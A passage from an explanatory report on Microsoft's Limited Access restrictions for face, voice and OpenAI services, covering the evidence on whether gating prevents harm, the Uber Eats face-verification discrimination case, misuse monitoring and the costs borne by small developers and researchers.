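| Video Indexer | Restricted (celebrity recognition and face identification) | Restricted |
| OpenAI models | Whole service listed | Designated models only |
| Changes to filters or abuse monitoring | Restricted | Restricted, with high-risk content now named |
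| Microsoft Discovery | Not listed | Restricted |

Speaker Recognition, which identified people by their voices, is the only service to have left the list. Microsoft had limited it to managed customers and their registered uses (*Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*). Bedhiafi (2025) wrote on the forum in August that Microsoft would retire it on 30 September. The later terms omit the service, which fits that date, so Microsoft appears to have retired it rather than opened it to everyone.

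Video Indexer remains restricted. Microsoft still required registration for its face identification and celebrity recognition in March 2026, and Microsoft repeated this in June.

Microsoft added two entries in 2026. SAMexpert dates the one for Guardrails for high-risk content to April and the one for Microsoft Discovery, a platform for scientific research, to June. Microsoft didn't mention Discovery in its summary of the June changes or explain in the terms why it restricted the platform. One possible reason is that a tool for designing useful chemicals might also help someone design dangerous ones.

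### Why Microsoft loosened the rules for OpenAI's models

In 2024 Microsoft justified restricting all of Azure OpenAI by saying it intended to protect the rights of individuals and society. In 2026 it used almost the same words to justify restricting only certain models, without explaining why the others no longer needed restrictions.

Better safeguards may partly explain why general registration seems to have ended. In July 2024 Microsoft introduced new default filters, including one against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). In November it began using language models to review suspicious activity, with human reviewers when necessary. Both changes came during the months when registration seems to have ended, and they would have made it easier to let customers in first and look for misuse afterwards.

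Limited computing capacity could explain some of the restrictions on individual models. Microsoft spoke of a "wait-list" for o1, and it exempted the smaller GPT-5 models, which are cheaper to run. For GPT-5.5, it automatically gives customers in the top two tiers a quota, or allowance of computing use, but some other customers must request one. The rules on image generators look more like a response to the risk of fake pictures than to limited capacity, since Microsoft required registration even for the small, cheap GPT-image-1-mini.

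Competition probably mattered too. OpenAI sells its models directly, so a developer whom Microsoft turned away could often get the same model from OpenAI. Microsoft would lose a sale and might not prevent any harm. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Amazon also sell synthetic voices, and Microsoft has kept its restrictions on those. It may have done so because the acceptable uses of a copied voice are far easier to list than those of a general-purpose model.

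## Evidence on whether restricting access prevents harm

Microsoft does not seem to have published how many companies have applied for Limited Access, how many it has refused, or how often it has audited customers or withdrawn their approval. The available evidence is therefore indirect.

### What Microsoft counts

In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft explained who had to register for Azure OpenAI and who could change its filters, but gave no numbers with that explanation. The 2026 report doesn't mention Limited Access, though it includes many other figures, such as the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features Microsoft reviewed before release in the year to June 2026.

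The closest thing to a count of misuse comes from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems. It received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of the cases, or about 80, as harm caused by AI and 28% as "not a vulnerability", though it warns that the data are noisy. Malicious use was among the most common subjects of the submissions, but Microsoft doesn't say how many involved customers with Limited Access approval.

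A count of refusals would be hard to interpret even if Microsoft published one. A refusal rate of 2% could mean that the rules deterred bad customers from applying, or that Microsoft approves almost everyone. It would be more useful to know how often approved customers misuse a service, compared with customers who never had to apply.

Microsoft may already have the data for such a comparison, because it stopped requiring registration for most of Azure OpenAI. In the forum thread that shitrit started, another user reported on 24 September 2024 that the documentation now listed all Azure customers as eligible. Microsoft could compare the rate of confirmed abuse before and after that change. The comparison would be imperfect because Microsoft also introduced new filters and better abuse detection that year, and better detection can raise the rate of confirmed abuse even when misuse is falling.

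Microsoft has published results for some of its other safeguards. It asked NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, to try to make Microsoft's Designer image generator illustrate false political stories. According to Microsoft, 12% of the 275 images had problematic content, and this fell to 3.6% after it improved the safeguards. The second test reused prompts that had exposed the problem, so Designer would probably do worse on new ones.

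Microsoft has also learned from restricting access temporarily. It first gave Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports, to just over 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports. Microsoft then revised the tool and released it more widely as a public preview. By the end of that preview, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Acceptance rates are weaker evidence than measures of accuracy, because a busy radiologist can miss a mistake. Still, Microsoft has reported nothing comparable about what it learns from Limited Access customers.

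### Uber's identity checks

A dispute over Uber's identity checks shows how a use Microsoft would probably approve might still do harm. Pa Edrissa Manjang began working as an Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Couriers had to pass a face recognition check to get work. Uber introduced the check to meet UK licensing requirements and used software based on Microsoft's technology, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*.

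Manjang repeatedly had trouble with these checks, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, published by the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator. Personnel Today reported that Uber Eats removed him from its platform in 2021 after a failed check and a subsequent automated process. The EHRC and a drivers' union funded his case.

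Manjang, who is black, claimed that the checks put him and other black drivers at a disadvantage because they were less likely to pass. Uber Eats asked the employment tribunal to throw out the claim without a full hearing. It argued that he had lost his access because of human error rather than the software, and that the error was unrelated to his race, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024).

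The judge let the claim continue in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The parties settled in March, before the 17-day hearing planned for November 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the software discriminated against Manjang. He received a payment, and Uber Eats has reinstated him.

Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles drivers biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that Microsoft had previously said its face recognition was less accurate for people from ethnic minorities. That makes Manjang's claim more plausible, but it doesn't show why his own check failed. Uber said its process included "robust human review", but it also told the tribunal that human error was to blame. If so, the review meant to catch the software's mistakes may have been part of the problem.

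Frequent checks can also turn a small difference in error rates between groups into a large difference in how many people are wrongly rejected. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one group of couriers in 0.1% of checks and another in 0.5%, and each courier takes 200 checks a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, for the first group and 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, for the second. Real errors probably cluster, because a poor reference photo can cause the same person to fail repeatedly. Fewer couriers would then be wrongly rejected, but each of them would be rejected more often.

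Uber removed Manjang a year before Microsoft began requiring approval for face recognition, so his case does not show that Limited Access failed. But Microsoft's current application form might not have prevented his removal, because verifying a worker's identity closely resembles uses that Microsoft approves. Microsoft also can't learn from the fixed list of uses how often a check will reject honest workers or what will happen to them afterwards.

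Microsoft's later code of conduct comes closer because it requires human oversight and a way for people to give feedback. According to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Baroness Falkner, who chaired the EHRC, said that nobody had told Manjang his account was being deactivated or given him a clear way to challenge the technology. Microsoft could have found such a weakness by auditing how a customer handles failed checks, but probably not by reading the customer's application for access.

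Microsoft generally answers such criticism by saying that it shares responsibility with its customers. That is reasonable, since Microsoft can't run Uber's appeals process, but a courier is not Microsoft's customer and may not know whose software rejected him. Manjang got his settlement by suing under discrimination law, with a regulator and a union paying for the case.

### Whether Microsoft can detect misuse

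If an application form can't reveal how a customer will behave, Microsoft could monitor the customer after approval. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) examined how a supplier might do this. The researchers worked at the University of Cambridge, and Microsoft was one of their funders.

Suppliers already record some of the necessary information because they charge by the request. They could also examine what customers send, what the model returns and any data it produces along the way. Javadi and colleagues suggest several patterns that might justify a closer look:

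- A very high rate of face requests, many faces in one image or a steady stream of different faces could indicate mass surveillance.
- Repeated searches for the same person in pictures from different places could mean that a customer is tracking them.
- Images containing both faces and placards could mean that a customer is monitoring a protest.

A supplier could also look for unexpected misuse by comparing a customer's activity with its own past behaviour or with that of other customers.

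Javadi and colleagues did not build or test such a detector, and they stress that these patterns only suggest possible misuse. An airport might send as many faces as a surveillance programme. False alarms could also greatly outnumber real cases. If 10 of 1,000 customers were misusing a service, and a detector caught 8 of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 58 customers, of whom only 8, or 14%, would be misusing the service. Microsoft would then need people to investigate each flagged customer.

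Limited Access could make this easier, because Microsoft would know each customer's stated use. A bank registered to verify new account holders should mostly compare one face with one other. If it began searching thousands of pictures for the same person, its activity would not match the use it had registered. Microsoft gave up this advantage for most OpenAI models when it stopped asking customers to register their uses.

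Monitoring would have been less likely to catch what Manjang described, because each of his checks would have looked like an ordinary comparison of two faces. Microsoft might have noticed that many checks were failing, but the requests wouldn't have shown who lost work as a result or whether they could appeal.

European privacy law makes close monitoring even harder. Javadi and colleagues argue that a supplier would probably need people's explicit consent to process their sensitive data for monitoring. To find out whether a customer was identifying protesters, for example, Microsoft might have to examine the protesters' pictures, but it couldn't ask for their consent without first working out who they were. Monitoring only request rates and other aggregate figures avoids much of this problem but reveals less about what a customer is doing. A law that required monitoring could provide a legal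 basis other than consent.

In the same paper, Javadi and colleagues thought suppliers might prefer to "play dumb" about illegal activity because of EU liability law. As the law stood in 2020, a company that passively hosted material for others could avoid liability for illegal activity it didn't know about, but had to act quickly once it knew. It was unclear whether AI services qualified for this protection. If they did, a supplier might lose it by actively monitoring its service.

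Microsoft was already limiting the rate of requests to its face service when the paper appeared, and it now monitors Azure OpenAI for abuse. Microsoft says that in March 2024 it also gave customers a tool that ranks their own users by signs of abuse. The customer decides what to do about those users. The tool helps when an honest company has a few dishonest users, but not when the company itself is misusing the service.

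Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million records. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that customers had been harmed, and it fixed the log. Copilot is not a Limited Access service, but the case shows why a supplier needs more than one record of what happened and why it helps to let outsiders look for problems.

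Requiring approval also does little to protect against criminals who don't apply. In February 2025, Microsoft announced action against a global cybercrime network that was abusing generative AI.

### Whether misuse moves elsewhere

A customer that Microsoft refuses may be able to buy the same capability from another company. By 2020 Google had declined to sell face recognition as a general service because of the potential for abuse. But Amazon sold a range of face services similar to Microsoft's, according to Javadi and colleagues.

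Freely available software is even harder to control, because a supplier can't recall copies of a program the way it can cut off a customer of its cloud service. Javadi and colleagues noted that people could easily make deepfake videos, which put one person's face on another's body, with online tutorials and open-source software from Google.

In May 2026, Microsoft still required registration for OpenAI's computer-use-preview, but it has also released Fara-7B, a small open-weight model that it says it designed specifically for computer use. People can download Fara-7B and run it on their own machines, so a developer whom Microsoft refused for computer-use-preview could use Fara-7B instead, outside Azure's abuse monitoring.

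Microsoft may have good reasons to treat the two models differently. Computer-use-preview may be more capable, and Microsoft may have limited computing capacity for it. But if registration is meant to control who can automate a computer, releasing Fara-7B weakens that control. Microsoft says it reviews its own models before release, and that review matters more for an open-weight model because the company can't revoke access later.

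Microsoft has another way to limit voice cloning in products that don't need it. When it added speech to Copilot in 2024, it worried that the underlying GPT-4o model might imitate a real person. Microsoft says it built a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices Copilot offers. This let Microsoft offer the feature without vetting each user, though the company gives no figure for how often the check works. The check wouldn't suit Custom Neural Voice, which is designed to reproduce a particular speaker.

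Restrictions can still help when alternatives exist, because some people will give up if the easiest option is closed, and others will end up with a worse tool or have to spend more time and money. Finding out how often this happens would require tracking what refused applicants did next. Without that information, Microsoft can reasonably say that it has kept some customers off its own service, but not that it has prevented the harm they might have caused.

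### Who bears the cost

Microsoft restricts its most sensitive voice and face services to managed customers. This mainly burdens small developers and independent researchers, who may be unable to get access even if their plans are harmless.

Posts on Microsoft's support forum describe trouble getting access, but they can't show how common it is because people who have no trouble rarely post there. In *Custom Avatar*, posted on 11 May 2026, Amrutha M (2026) wrote that she had applied to create a custom avatar and heard nothing. A moderator replied the same day that approval usually took one or two weeks. On 28 May, another moderator told her that only managed customers were eligible and suggested she contact the sales team.

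The rules for Azure OpenAI caused similar confusion in 2024. In July, a Microsoft employee told a user named shitrit that the registration form should work again, but two months later another user still found it closed.

Developers who can't get an answer may choose another supplier. If that supplier has weaker controls, Microsoft's restriction could leave even well-meaning developers with fewer safeguards than Azure would have given them. The restriction could also lead developers to drop a useful project, such as an avatar for someone who has difficulty speaking.

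Keeping researchers out can also leave problems undiscovered, because researchers are among the people most likely to find what Microsoft has missed, as they did with speech recognition in 2020. A similar study of Azure Face would now need Microsoft's approval, even though Microsoft publishes no error rates by demographic group.

Microsoft supports some outside research. In 2026 it launched the External Red Team Alliance, which gives unrestricted funding to 18 university labs studying AI safety and security. Microsoft says it has also provided Microsoft Discovery to scientists through a US government research programme. It later added Discovery to the Limited Access list. These programmes make research easier for the researchers they include. But a researcher who wants to compare Azure Face's error rates across racial groups still needs Microsoft's permission, even though the results might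 reflect badly on its product.
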